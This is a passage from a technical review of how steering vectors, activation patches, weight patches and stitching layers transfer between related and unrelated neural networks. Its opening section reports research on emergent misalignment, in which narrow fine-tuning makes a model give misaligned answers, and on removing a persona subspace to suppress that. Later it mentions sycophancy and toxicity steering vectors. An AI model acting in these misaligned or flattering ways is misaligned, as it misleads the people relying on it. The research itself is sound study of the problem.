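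The effect was larger when Nadaf removed the subspace throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, scoring 0.000 instead of 0.902. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the intervention removed something specific to misalignment or the model's ability to portray any bad character.

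Unlike the backtracking direction, the persona subspace already affects behaviour in the ancestor, so fine-tuning did not have to create a readout for it. The subspace may have come from post-training rather than pretraining, since Nadaf's ancestor model had already been post-trained as an assistant.

### Where activations shift and where adapters write

Nadaf deleted the persona subspace from the adapter's weights, but misalignment didn't fall. The persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight change by size. Blocking weight updates along the subspace during training also had almost no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the block. These runs trained fewer weight matrices than the runs that removed the subspace from activations, so the two experiments are not exactly comparable.

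The direction in which an adapter shifts later activations can differ from the direction its weights write. Suppose an adapter at layer 5 writes (0, 1), and layer 6 converts this to (1, 0). Activations measured at layer 18 will shift along (1, 0), but deleting (1, 0) from the adapter's output does nothing, because the adapter never wrote it. Something like this may happen in Nadaf's model. The basis used for the failed edits overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as expected by chance, whereas the fine-tunes' updates were concentrated in weight directions that they shared. Nadaf treats these shared directions and the persona subspace as two aspects of one structure, but has not measured their overlap.

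The difference matters for transfer because an adapter and a steering vector depend on different parts of the recipient. In the example, a steering vector added at layer 18 needs only the layers after 18 to work as they did in the donor. The adapter also needs the recipient's layer 6 to convert (0, 1) to (1, 0).

These results all come from one model and one fine-tuning method. Nadaf cites a report by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across open-weight models, so the shared direction may be less general than the agreement of 0.90 suggests.

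### Patching the expected coordinates

Activation patching between checkpoints (saved versions of a model) tests whether a visible change in the activations causes a change in behaviour. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Llama-3.1-8B answered 36.3% of 1,074 such questions correctly. It made no mistakes when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but its accuracy dropped quickly for larger sums.

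Earlier research had found that this model represents numbers partly as points on circles. On a circle with period 10, the number n lies at

(cos 2πn/10, sin 2πn/10)

so 3 and 13 share a point. Todd and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter on the correct answers, which raised accuracy to 71.9%. They trained another without any answers, only to move the model's layer-18 activations for the month and the offset towards ideal circles. This adapter reached 73.3%. The circles became cleaner with both adapters, which suggested that cleaner circles were the reason for the improvement.

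To test this, they copied the fine-tuned model's coordinates on those circles, 14 numbers per question, into the base model at layer 18. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying coordinates in a random subspace of the same size had an equally small effect.

To find the directions that did matter, they subtracted the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's for every question. They then used a singular value decomposition (a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors) to rank directions by how much the two models differed along them. Copying the activations along the top 16 directions raised accuracy to 68.9%, and copying them along the top 64 raised it to 73.0%. With 64 random directions, accuracy was 37.2%.

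If the fine-tuned model's accuracy is the native effect, retention is (73.0 − 36.3)/(73.3 − 36.3) = 0.99 for the 64 directions, 0.88 for the top 16 and 0.03 for the circles. Todd and colleagues report about 91–94% recovery with 16 directions for their two adapters, but they divide one accuracy by another without subtracting the base model's accuracy, so their figure also counts questions that the base model already answered correctly.

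A changed readout can't explain why patching the circles failed, because the adapters sat at layers 3 and 4 and all the layers after 18 had the same weights in both models. The expected coordinates weren't carrying most of the improvement at layer 18. When Todd and colleagues replaced each question's coordinates along the top 16 directions with the average for all questions with the same sum, accuracy was still 60.5%. With the average for all questions with the same offset, it was 22.2%, well below the base model's accuracy. These directions therefore seem to carry mainly the sum, while the patched circles represented the month and the offset. The model may already have done much of the addition by layer 18, in which case cleaner versions of the month and offset arrived too late to be used.

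The 73.0% is a more limited result than a steering vector's success, because Todd and colleagues chose the directions on the same questions they used for scoring. They also gave each question the fine-tuned model's own activation for that question, whereas a steering vector is the same for every prompt. The averages for each sum are closer to a reusable component, but they recovered less.

### Patching different parts of the prompt

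In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked whether post-training changes what a model represents about a text or how it uses that information to answer a question. The models had to judge whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Each prompt contained a text, then the question, then a cue for the answer.

The measure was sensitivity, written d′. It depends on the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one. A probability of 50% gives a d′ of 0, and 62% gives about 0.43. A negative d′ means the model tends to give human texts higher "AI" scores than AI texts.

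Laubrock patched between the base and supervised fine-tuned checkpoints of two models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues, lowered d′ in both models on a set of 238 textbook summaries. Probes still separated the texts almost perfectly, so the models had the information but didn't use it. The table shows d′ after patching at layer 16 of 32. For the text in OLMo 2, it gives the range across 12 layers.

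| Recipient | No patch | Donor's activations at the text | Donor's activations after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Apertus, fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2, base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 |

Copying the activations at the question and answer cue transferred the effect of fine-tuning in both directions, while copying those at the text changed little. This suggests that fine-tuning changed how the later positions use information from the text. Laubrock found a similar pattern in a case where post-training improved the answers. Several base models judged the truth of negated statements poorly, and by the middle layers the improvement from post-training was again at the positions after the statement.

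The result holds only from about the middle of the network onward. In Apertus, copying the activations at the text transferred part of the change up to layer 12, lowering the base model's d′ from 0.43 to between 0.21 and 0.33. In OLMo 2, copying them had no effect at any layer. By layer 16, later positions have already used attention to collect information from the recipient's own text activations, so the lack of an effect from a patch there doesn't mean that the representation of the text is irrelevant.

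### Hybrids that resemble neither parent

One score in the table is well below those of both Apertus checkpoints. The base model scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned model −0.04, but the base model with the fine-tuned model's later activations scored −0.42.

Laubrock saw similar results after joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other. With the first eight layers from the fine-tuned Apertus and the rest from the base model, d′ was −0.50. With only the first layer from the fine-tuned model, it was 0.73, higher than in either parent. For the textbook summaries, d′ was reliably outside the parents' range in 6 of the 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of the 18 OLMo 2 hybrids.

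Such hybrids make patching results harder to interpret. If a copied component has a larger effect than the whole fine-tuned model, it must be interacting with the recipient in a way that happens in neither parent model, so it can't be treated simply as the part that contains the change.

Joining the layers doesn't damage the models in general. Every hybrid still predicted ordinary text well, with low perplexity. On a control task about the truth of factual statements, the hybrids stayed within 0.08 of their parents' range. However, the models were good at this task, while their judgments of the summaries were close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. Laubrock notes that a fairer control would be another task near chance that fine-tuning had left unchanged.

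The same experiments test the assumption that related models share coordinates. Laubrock trained probes on one checkpoint and applied them to another. At the text positions, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth across six model families. At the last prompt position, where the answer forms, the loss grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. A vector copied into that region could fail because the coordinates have changed. This problem is probably smaller at layer 10, where Ward and colleagues intervened, and their cosine of 0.74 is consistent with this.

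### Copying the weights of single heads and neurons

Activation patching finds where a signal is present, which can differ from where fine-tuning changed the weights. Suppose fine-tuning alters one early neuron, and an unaltered attention head later passes on the neuron's signal. Copying the head's activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model reproduces the behaviour, but copying the head's weights does nothing.

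In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on instructions such as answering in English capitals. Their main pair was Llama-3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version. They first computed an instruction vector in the tuned model, as the mean difference between prompts with and without the instruction. Adding this vector to the middle to late layers of the base model recovered part of the tuned model's advantage. The backtracking vectors, by contrast, had no visible effect in the base model. However, the six instructions in the study were a favourable selection, because Sun and colleagues left out those whose vectors were too weak.

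They then replaced the weights of one component at a time and measured how much of the difference between the models this restored:

effect = [F(base + component) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

F is the similarity between the model's activation at a chosen layer and the instruction vector. This is a retention ratio in which the fully tuned model provides the native effect. Both models must have the same architecture, and the weights to copy must be chosen carefully. For an MLP neuron, Sun and colleagues copied all incoming and outgoing weights. For an attention head, they copied only the weights that form its queries and output, because several heads may share the rest.

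Activation patching identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in early layers. On the capitals task, disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons produce the signal and the heads route it. To support this, they traced which neurons supply each of the top 20 heads. On average, weight patching had also identified about 35% of a head's traced neurons.

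Comparisons with randomly selected components help rule out that any large replacement would work. The neurons were also partly specific to the task. When Sun and colleagues restored the top 2,000 neurons for one instruction, they usually saw the largest recovery on that instruction and weaker effects on the other five.

Testing every neuron this way took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. A first-order estimate takes only seconds. It multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of F with respect to that weight and adds up the results. Its top 1,000 neurons included 80% of the top 1,000 from exact patching in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger one, so it is better for choosing which neurons to test than for replacing the test.

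### Transplanting whole modules

Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, copied much larger parts, whole weight matrices from attention modules and MLPs. They treated matrices with the same name and shape as compatible. To choose which to copy, they ran both models on the same input and ranked the matrices by how much the average size of their outputs differed between the two models. They then copied between 8 and 128 matrices from the model that did better on a set of maths questions into the other.

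One pair was Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version. With answers of up to 512 tokens, the base model's accuracy rose from 6% to 14%, compared with 30% for the tuned model. The other pair was Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. With a limit of 32 tokens, accuracy rose from 6% to 12%, although the donor scored 8%. Yoon and colleagues report this as a recovery of 300% and suggest that interaction between the transplanted modules and the rest of the model raised accuracy above that of both originals.

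The evidence for this is weak. There were only 50 questions, so the 300% describes a rise from three correct answers to six, while the donor model scored four. Yoon and colleagues tried transplanting five different numbers of matrices and reported the one that scored best on those same questions. They had no control with randomly chosen matrices. Few step-by-step solutions fit into 32 tokens, so a transplant that just made the model answer sooner could look like an improvement in mathematics. The Gemma result at 512 tokens doesn't have this last problem, but it is still only a rise from three correct answers to seven.

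### What relatives leave open about unrelated models

Yoon and colleagues' compatibility test would also accept two separately trained networks with the same architecture, even though their coordinates need not match. The models in these experiments could exchange parts because they had inherited their coordinates from a common ancestor, so the results don't show whether separate training runs arrive at similar coordinates. The Phi pair's common ancestry is slightly uncertain, because Yoon and colleagues describe Phi-3.5 as an update with additional training but don't establish that it started from Phi-3's weights.

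Vectors have the same limitation. The backtracking vector works in a descendant of Llama, but that is no reason to expect it to work unchanged in a reasoning model built on Qwen, or to assume that Qwen's base model has an equivalent direction. Likewise, Nadaf's three fine-tunes all started from one checkpoint. Their agreement is good evidence about how that checkpoint represents bad characters, but as evidence about networks in general, it is closer to one observation than to three.

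Failed transfers between related models are more informative about unrelated models than successful ones are. If fine-tuning alone can change how later layers use a direction while barely changing the direction itself, that use could also differ between unrelated models, however well an alignment map fits.

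## Joining two networks with a trained layer

In model stitching, a researcher joins the first part of one trained network to the second part of another and measures how well the hybrid performs. This tests an alignment map and the recipient's readout together, and the networks don't need a common ancestor. Laubrock's hybrids had no layer between the two parts because both checkpoints had inherited the same coordinates, but separately trained networks need a small trained layer at the join. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method for image classifiers, and most of the evidence still comes from them.

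### How stitching works

The researcher picks a layer in each network, then removes the donor's later layers and the recipient's earlier ones. For an image x, let h(x) be the donor's activation at the cut, and let R be the recipient's remaining layers. The stitching layer multiplies the activation by a matrix M and adds an offset b:

hybrid(x) = R(M h(x) + b)

The researcher freezes the weights on both sides, trains only M and b, and tests the hybrid on new images. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the loss in performance the stitching penalty:

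penalty = error(hybrid) − error(recipient)

If the recipient misclassifies 5% of images and the hybrid misclassifies 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A negative penalty means the hybrid misclassifies fewer images than the recipient.

Most of these experiments use convolutional networks, a common design for images. Their activations contain a list of numbers for each position in the image, much as a transformer's activations contain one for each token. The stitching layer applies the same M and b at every position.

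Lenc and Vedaldi explain why the layer has to be weak. If the donor's activation keeps enough detail to reconstruct the image, a powerful layer could rebuild the image and do the work of the recipient's missing layers itself. Such a layer would work with any donor that keeps this much detail, so its success would reveal nothing about how the two networks represent images. Success with a linear map is more informative.

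Bansal and colleagues checked that their stitching layer was too weak to make up for a useless donor by replacing the donor with an untrained network with random weights. The hybrid performed much worse, especially when they joined the networks at later layers. When they instead retrained all of the recipient's remaining layers, trained and random donors could give similar results. Without any stitching layer, the test would be too strict, since the hybrid could fail just because the two networks order their neurons differently.

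### The early results

Lenc and Vedaldi wanted to know whether two networks that end up with different weights after training on the same data differ in any important way. They called their hybrid networks "Franken-CNNs", after convolutional neural networks (CNNs). According to Bansal and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places worked in AlexNet, a well-known object classifier.

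Bansal and colleagues tested pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights and training samples. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and several architectures, including a vision transformer and ResNet-18 (an 18-layer network that adds each block's output to a running sum). Joining the two networks gave a penalty of at most about 3 points at every layer they tried. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they joined ResNet-50 networks that had learned their features without labels to one trained with labels, with a penalty of at most about 5 points.

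They also compared stitching with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. For two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with labels and one without, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. This is partly because CKA counts everything in the activations. Adding 1,000 random numbers to the donor's activation would lower CKA, but a stitching layer can give those numbers a weight of zero.

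Some hybrids performed better than the network that received the early layers. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved one trained on 10,000. Early layers from a wide network also improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. Bansal and colleagues concluded that better networks learn better versions of the same representations.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, independently found much the same. They joined pairs of ten-layer networks and pairs of ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10, as well as pairs of Inception V1 networks trained to assign 40 labels to photographs of faces. In ResNet-20, the hybrid's accuracy divided by the recipient's was close to 100% at most layers. The lowest figure was 80%, when the networks were joined just after the first layer. Wider networks were easier to join.

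### Two ways to train the layer

Csiszárik and colleagues trained the stitching layer in two ways. Task matching chooses the M and b that make the hybrid's final output as accurate as possible:

minimise the average of loss(R(M h(x) + b), y)

Here y is the correct label or, in a common variant, the recipient's own output for the same image. Activation matching ignores the output and makes the converted activation as close as possible to the recipient's own activation at the cut, k(x):

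minimise the average of ‖M h(x) + b − k(x)‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution and needs no labels. The result is an alignment map like the one Bello and colleagues fitted between Gemma models.

The two objectives gave different results for the same pairs of networks. Activation matching worked fairly well at almost every layer of the ten-layer network and at many layers of ResNet-20. At several other layers, accuracy collapsed with activation matching but not with task matching. In later layers, a rotation did as well as the best linear map.

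For example, suppose that the recipient's activation is a single number, always 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and that its readout classifies an image as a cat if the number exceeds 0.8. The donor's number is noisier. It is 0.6 or 1.4 for cats and −0.4 or 0.4 for dogs, and all four values are equally common.

The least-squares fit, about 0.61h + 0.20, converts the two cat values to 0.56 and 1.05 and the two dog values to −0.05 and 0.44. Half of the cats fall below the cutoff of 0.8, so the hybrid gets only 75% of images right. The converted numbers are close to the recipient's own, with an average squared error of about 0.1, but some of the errors are enough to put a cat on the wrong side of the cutoff.

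Task matching can produce the map 5h − 2, which converts the cat values to 1 and 5 and the dog values to −4 and 0. Every image is now classified correctly, but the average squared error is 8. The recipient's own activations never reach 5 or −4.

In this example, activation matching underestimates how well the donor separates cats from dogs, while task matching gives perfect accuracy even though half of the activations are abnormal. The early results relied mainly on task matching, so critics checked whether real networks also had abnormal activations despite high accuracy.

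### High scores from distant layers

Early layers of an image network mostly respond to simple patterns, and later layers to classes of object, so if a stitch detects similar representations, an early layer should match other early layers better than late ones. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues tested this in *Model Stitching* (2023) with 16 small residual networks of 10 to 18 layers, each over 90% accurate on CIFAR-10. They used task matching to join all 256 ordered pairs of networks at every combination of blocks.

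Accuracy was high whenever the donor's cut was at least as deep, relative to the network's length, as the recipient's. For example, a layer near the end of the donor could feed a layer near the start of the recipient. Hybrids with untrained networks mostly performed badly, so the stitching layer was not learning the whole task by itself.

Hernandez and colleagues proposed two explanations. Later layers may keep more detail about the image than researchers usually assume, or the stitching layer may produce activations that differ from the recipient's own but still lead to the right class. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the converted activations were from the recipient's own. The distance was usually greater with task matching than with activation matching, but not by enough to settle the question.

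*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) provides stronger evidence for the second explanation. Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and measured how often each method identified the right layer as the most similar. The right layer is the layer itself when a network is compared with itself, and the layer in the same position when two networks with the same architecture are compared.

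| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Activation matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Guessing would give about 13% for ResNet-18 and 8% for the transformer. Task matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself, which no similarity measure should do. Every method had trouble with separately trained transformers, so the last column is weak evidence against task matching in particular.

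Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the recipient's normal activations from those produced by unrelated images. For the hybrids, they calculated the probability that the detector rated a random stitched activation as more abnormal than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 would mean that the detector couldn't tell them apart. With task matching, the probability was often close to 1, even in hybrids with excellent accuracy. Some layers gave such high values even when a network was joined to itself, where the stitching layer started as the identity map and had nothing to correct.

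With activation matching, only hybrids with normal activations were accurate. Balogh and Jelasity therefore prefer it as a measure of similarity. They still consider task matching useful for showing that two layers are incompatible, because it is a lenient test that compatible layers should pass.

A failure to join two networks isn't conclusive either, because training may miss a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues got their most stable results by starting task matching from the least-squares solution, and they note that earlier researchers got stuck on poor maps.

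### Networks that use different cues

A hybrid can also perform well when its two halves were trained to use different properties of the image. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained such networks on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with coloured backgrounds added. One ResNet-18 learned to recognise digits on backgrounds of random colours, so only shape was useful. Another learned to recognise the background colour behind random digits. Smith and colleagues then trained the stitching layer on images where a given digit always appeared on the same background colour. The hybrid with the colour network as donor and the digit network as recipient was more accurate than the digit network alone at every layer they tried.

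The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, a further experiment used a donor trained on plain coloured images with no digits and joined it to a recipient trained on greyscale digits. The stitching layer was also trained and tested on plain coloured images, with each colour assigned to one of the ten digit classes. The hybrid was 100% accurate at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the recipient on ordinary digits.

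They also removed the donor altogether. They drew ten random vectors, one for each class, and used 6,000 noisy copies of each as activations. A stitching layer trained on these also reached full accuracy.

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the donor's activations form well-separated clusters. Accuracy fell when they increased the noise around the random vectors. Separation helps because the layer only has to send each cluster to a place where the recipient's readout gives the required class. A matrix can send any ten linearly independent vectors to any ten targets, and ten random vectors with hundreds of entries are almost certainly independent.

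Bansal and colleagues' control with an untrained donor doesn't detect this, because an untrained network doesn't group images by class and so gives the stitching layer no clusters to relabel. The control shows that the layer can't create the classes by itself, but a donor that formed its clusters from the wrong cues will still pass.

The relabelling is easiest to see in an experiment that used the same digit network as both donor and recipient. Smith and colleagues shifted the training labels by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. At later layers, the hybrid learned the shifted labels about as well as the original network had learned the correct ones, even though the network must represent 7s and 8s differently to tell them apart.

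Tests with ResNet-50 gave more mixed results. Random clusters joined to an ImageNet classifier reached 97–100% accuracy from the third block onwards, but only 4–5% at the first two. Smith and colleagues also joined an ImageNet network to one that recognises ten birds from pictures of their songs, and trained the stitching layer on ten classes of photographs. When they joined the networks just before the recipient's final layer, the hybrid reached 88%, compared with the recipient's 78% on birdsong. At the five earlier points, it reached between 15% and 76%.

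Success at the final layer is weak evidence of anything about birdsong. If W is the recipient's final matrix, the hybrid computes W(Mh + b), which is a linear classifier applied to the donor's activation. Training M can produce almost any such classifier, whatever the recipient learned. In the theory of Insulla and colleagues, which includes this case, a linear readout makes the stitching error equivalent to an ordinary model's error. The random clusters are a stronger example because at the third block the recipient still had many nonlinear layers to apply.

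Some networks did not join well. When a network trained on images with misleading textures was the donor for the ordinary ImageNet classifier, the combined network reached at most 49% accuracy, compared with 76% for the classifier alone. Smith and colleagues ran each of these larger experiments only once and didn't tune the training, so a better stitching layer may exist.

These experiments show that the penalty in the early studies would have looked much the same if the networks had used different cues, though not that they did. They also weaken the claim that a negative penalty is a sign of a better representation. When Smith and colleagues exchanged donor and recipient, some hybrids outperformed their recipients in both directions, and joining the digit network to itself also raised accuracy. The stitching layer therefore seems to do some useful processing of its own.

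### Two proposed repairs

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a training objective between the two existing ones, called functional latent alignment. It compares the hybrid with the intact recipient at the cut and at every later layer except the output. With kₗ for the recipient's activation at layer l, and k̂ₗ for the hybrid's:

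minimise the average over images and layers of ‖k̂ₗ(x) − kₗ(x)‖ / ‖kₗ(x)‖

Dividing by the length of kₗ stops layers with large activations from dominating the comparison. An error at the cut counts more if the later layers amplify it and less if it has little effect on them. In the cat and dog example, the map 5h − 2 would score badly because the comparison includes the cut itself.

This objective alone doesn't solve the problem of different cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 donor on CIFAR-10 images with small coloured patterns that gave away the class. Without the patterns, the donor performed only slightly better than chance. They joined it to an ordinary CIFAR-10 recipient and trained the joining layer on images with the patterns. In deep layers, the hybrid's predictions closely matched the recipient's under every objective, including activation matching and functional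 latent alignment.

Their other repair, invariance-aware stitching, changes the images used to train the layer. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the donor's activation at the cut is almost the same as for the real image. They then train the stitching layer on these synthetic images, taking the targets from the recipient's response to each one, and test the hybrid on real images.

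Suppose the donor recognises cats only by a coloured pattern. A synthetic "cat" image then needs only that pattern and doesn't have to look like a cat. It produces the same donor activation as a real cat, but the recipient, which uses the animal's shape, may respond differently. The stitching layer learns to produce that response and fails on real cats. If both networks ignore the same differences between images, the training targets stay consistent and the hybrid still works.

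With this method, agreement for the pattern-based donor fell to chance. It fell less for a donor trained without labels, and less still for one that differed from the recipient only in its starting weights. Training on the synthetic images with the original labels gave results similar to ordinary stitching, so the images still contained what the donor needed to distinguish the classes.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested whether the stitching layer could use a cue that neither network had learned. They joined a donor trained on ten ImageNet classes to a CIFAR-10 recipient and added class-specific patterns to the images. They measured reliance on the patterns by comparing agreement when the patterns matched the classes with agreement after shuffling them between classes. Ordinary stitching relied on the patterns under every objective, while invariance-aware stitching reduced this reliance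 substantially, often almost to zero. The main findings held for other architectures and for a 100-class version of ImageNet.

The repairs don't give a single best measure. In transformers, matching the recipient's outputs generally produced the highest agreement but also relied more on the added patterns. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of true functional similarity to check their scores against.

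A low score is also somewhat ambiguous. The synthetic images can look like noise to a person, and two networks might respond to them differently even if they use the same cues in photographs. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors) scored higher with each other than ordinary networks did. This could mean that their representations are more similar, that they respond more consistently to unusual images, or both.

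### What a stitch shows about information and mechanism

If a task-trained stitch succeeds on the test data, the donor's activations must contain the information needed to separate the classes, in a form that a linear map can extract for the recipient's later layers to use. This information may concern different properties of the input from those the recipient normally uses, as the coloured backgrounds show. A successful activation-matched stitch is stronger evidence that the two networks share information, because the donor's activations must also predict the recipient's fairly well, at least in the directions that affect the output.

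Neither result shows that the two networks share a mechanism. The donor's earlier layers might have computed the same activations differently, and replacing them with the recipient's own would not reveal this. After the cut, the hybrid uses the recipient's weights, so its success can't show that the donor's later layers worked similarly. Agreement at every later layer would show that the recipient processes the converted activations much as it processes its own, but it would not test the donor's later layers.

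The distinction also matters for steering vectors. Suppose a stitching layer only has to preserve whether an image shows a cat or a dog. Under task matching, M may send a direction for the photograph's brightness to zero and still have a low penalty. Activation matching is more likely to preserve that direction, provided that brightness varies in the images used to fit the map and affects the recipient's activations.

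Language models may be harder to join by relabelling clusters. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a linear layer with an offset can map at most 4,097 independent points to arbitrary targets. That is enough for ten classes but fewer than the number of tokens in most vocabularies, and a language model must also get the tokens' relative probabilities right. A low penalty between language models should therefore be stronger evidence than one between ten-class image networks. However, Balogh and Jelasity, Smith and colleagues, and Athanasiadis and colleagues worked only with image and audio data, so their experiments don't test this. Researchers who use affine stitches to transfer steering vectors between language models can check more directly by adding the converted vector to the recipient and measuring the change in its behaviour.

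## Translating steering vectors between separately trained models

To transfer a steering vector, an alignment map only has to get one direction right, whereas a stitching layer has to carry everything the recipient model needs to classify an image or predict a word. Researchers can check the transfer by adding the converted vector to the recipient and measuring its behaviour. They have tried such transfers between different sizes of the same model and between models from different companies.

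### The procedure

The most carefully controlled experiment is in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, which moved vectors among Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. It first ran the models on 12,800 neutral passages, which were 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half. It recorded the activation at the last token of each passage, at a layer about 44% of the way through each model.

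Choosing layers by relative depth is common but somewhat arbitrary. Chen and colleagues instead fixed the donor layer and chose the recipient layer whose activations correlated best with the donor layer's on a small sample of text.

With h(x) for the donor's activation and k(x) for the recipient's, the map comes from a penalised regression:

minimise Σ ‖M h(x) + b − k(x)‖² + α‖M‖²

Llama's activations have 4,096 entries, so 12,800 passages provide only about three examples per entry. Without the penalty, the regression would fit chance patterns in the sample. The researchers chose α by testing the map on another 3,200 passages.

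The alternative is to allow only a rotation R, which can be computed exactly. If the rows of X and Y are the two models' activations with their averages subtracted, a singular value decomposition gives XᵀY = USVᵀ, and the best rotation is R = UVᵀ. A rotation is less likely to overfit, but it can't stretch some axes more than others.

The carried vector is Mv, without the offset b. Its length needs to be reset, because the penalty shrinks it and models use very different scales. The average variance per coordinate within a class of texts was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000–7,000 in Gemma. The researchers therefore scaled the carried vector to length 1, called it u, and added it in proportion to the length of the recipient's activation:

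h → h + a‖h‖u

They compared vectors at equal side effects, measured by how much steering changed the recipient's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences:

K = average of KL(p before steering ‖ p after steering)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the probabilities don't change. Comparing all effects at the same K keeps the translated or native vector from looking better just because it disturbs the model more. Two controls described earlier test whether the direction matters, using random vectors, and whether the pairing matters, using maps fitted on shuffled pairs.

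### Maps fitted on token vectors

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between two models without running either on any text. Each model has an output vector for every token, which it multiplies with the final activation to score that token. Their method, Emb2Emb, takes these vectors for 100,000 tokens and uses least squares to find the matrix that best turns the donor's vectors into the recipient's. The models must have the same vocabulary, so Lee and colleagues stayed within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families.

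Lee and colleagues transferred vectors for seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or preferring an immediate reward, from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. They tested the larger model on questions with two options. In most cases, as steering strength varied, the probability of the option showing the behaviour changed in much the same way as with the model's own vector. In GPT-2, subtracting a transferred toxicity vector usually reduced toxic text about as much as subtracting the model's own. The results are shown as curves and bars, without retention ratios.

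This works even in a model's middle layers, which is somewhat surprising because the output vectors describe the coordinates at the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so part of a vector added early may survive to the last layer. Consistent with this, when they transferred a vector for short-sighted choices from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter one, the tokens nearest to the vector included "simpler" and "immediate".

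A map fitted on output vectors may also be wrong for steering vectors. Output vectors transfer by the same rule as probes, because the model takes their dot products with the final activation. If a matrix M maps one model's final activations to the other's, a map fitted on output vectors should approach (M⁻¹)ᵀ, whereas steering vectors should be mapped by M. The two matrices are equal up to scale when M is a rotation combined with uniform scaling. This may be nearly true within the families that Lee and colleagues steered, because the cosine similarities among 20,000 tokens were strongly correlated between most models of the same family. Gemma 2 was an exception, and they didn't test steering on it.

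Using the wrong rule can sharply reduce retention when steering vectors are transferred between model families. As a control, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* transferred steering vectors with the probe rule. Retention was lower than with the steering rule in all 12 comparisons, and in one it fell from 0.62 to −0.13. These maps came from middle-layer activations, so the result does not directly test Emb2Emb.

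### From one size to another

Chen and colleagues worked with pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. For each pair, they trained two maps, one in each direction, on web text by activation matching. Before moving any vectors, they joined the models with these maps and measured the loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
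|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The hybrid of GPT-2 small and medium was almost as good as GPT-2 small, which fits Chen and colleagues' view that the weaker model limits the hybrid. The other hybrids were clearly worse than both of the models they combined. In the hybrid of Gemma 2B's early layers and Gemma 9B's later layers, the typical probability of the correct token was about 2.5 times lower than in Gemma 9B alone. The maps had learned only to match activations, so these losses aren't subject to the relabelling problem that affects stitches trained on a task.

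For the steering experiment, Chen and colleagues computed a vector for each of 20 European languages from translated speeches in the European Parliament. They steered by setting the activation's component along the vector to its average value on text in that language. They recalculated this average in the recipient, so they still had to run some text in the target language through it, even though the direction came from the donor. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language for 163 prompts with no instruction to use it. Without steering, this was never above 1%.

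| Language | 2B, native | 2B, carried from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
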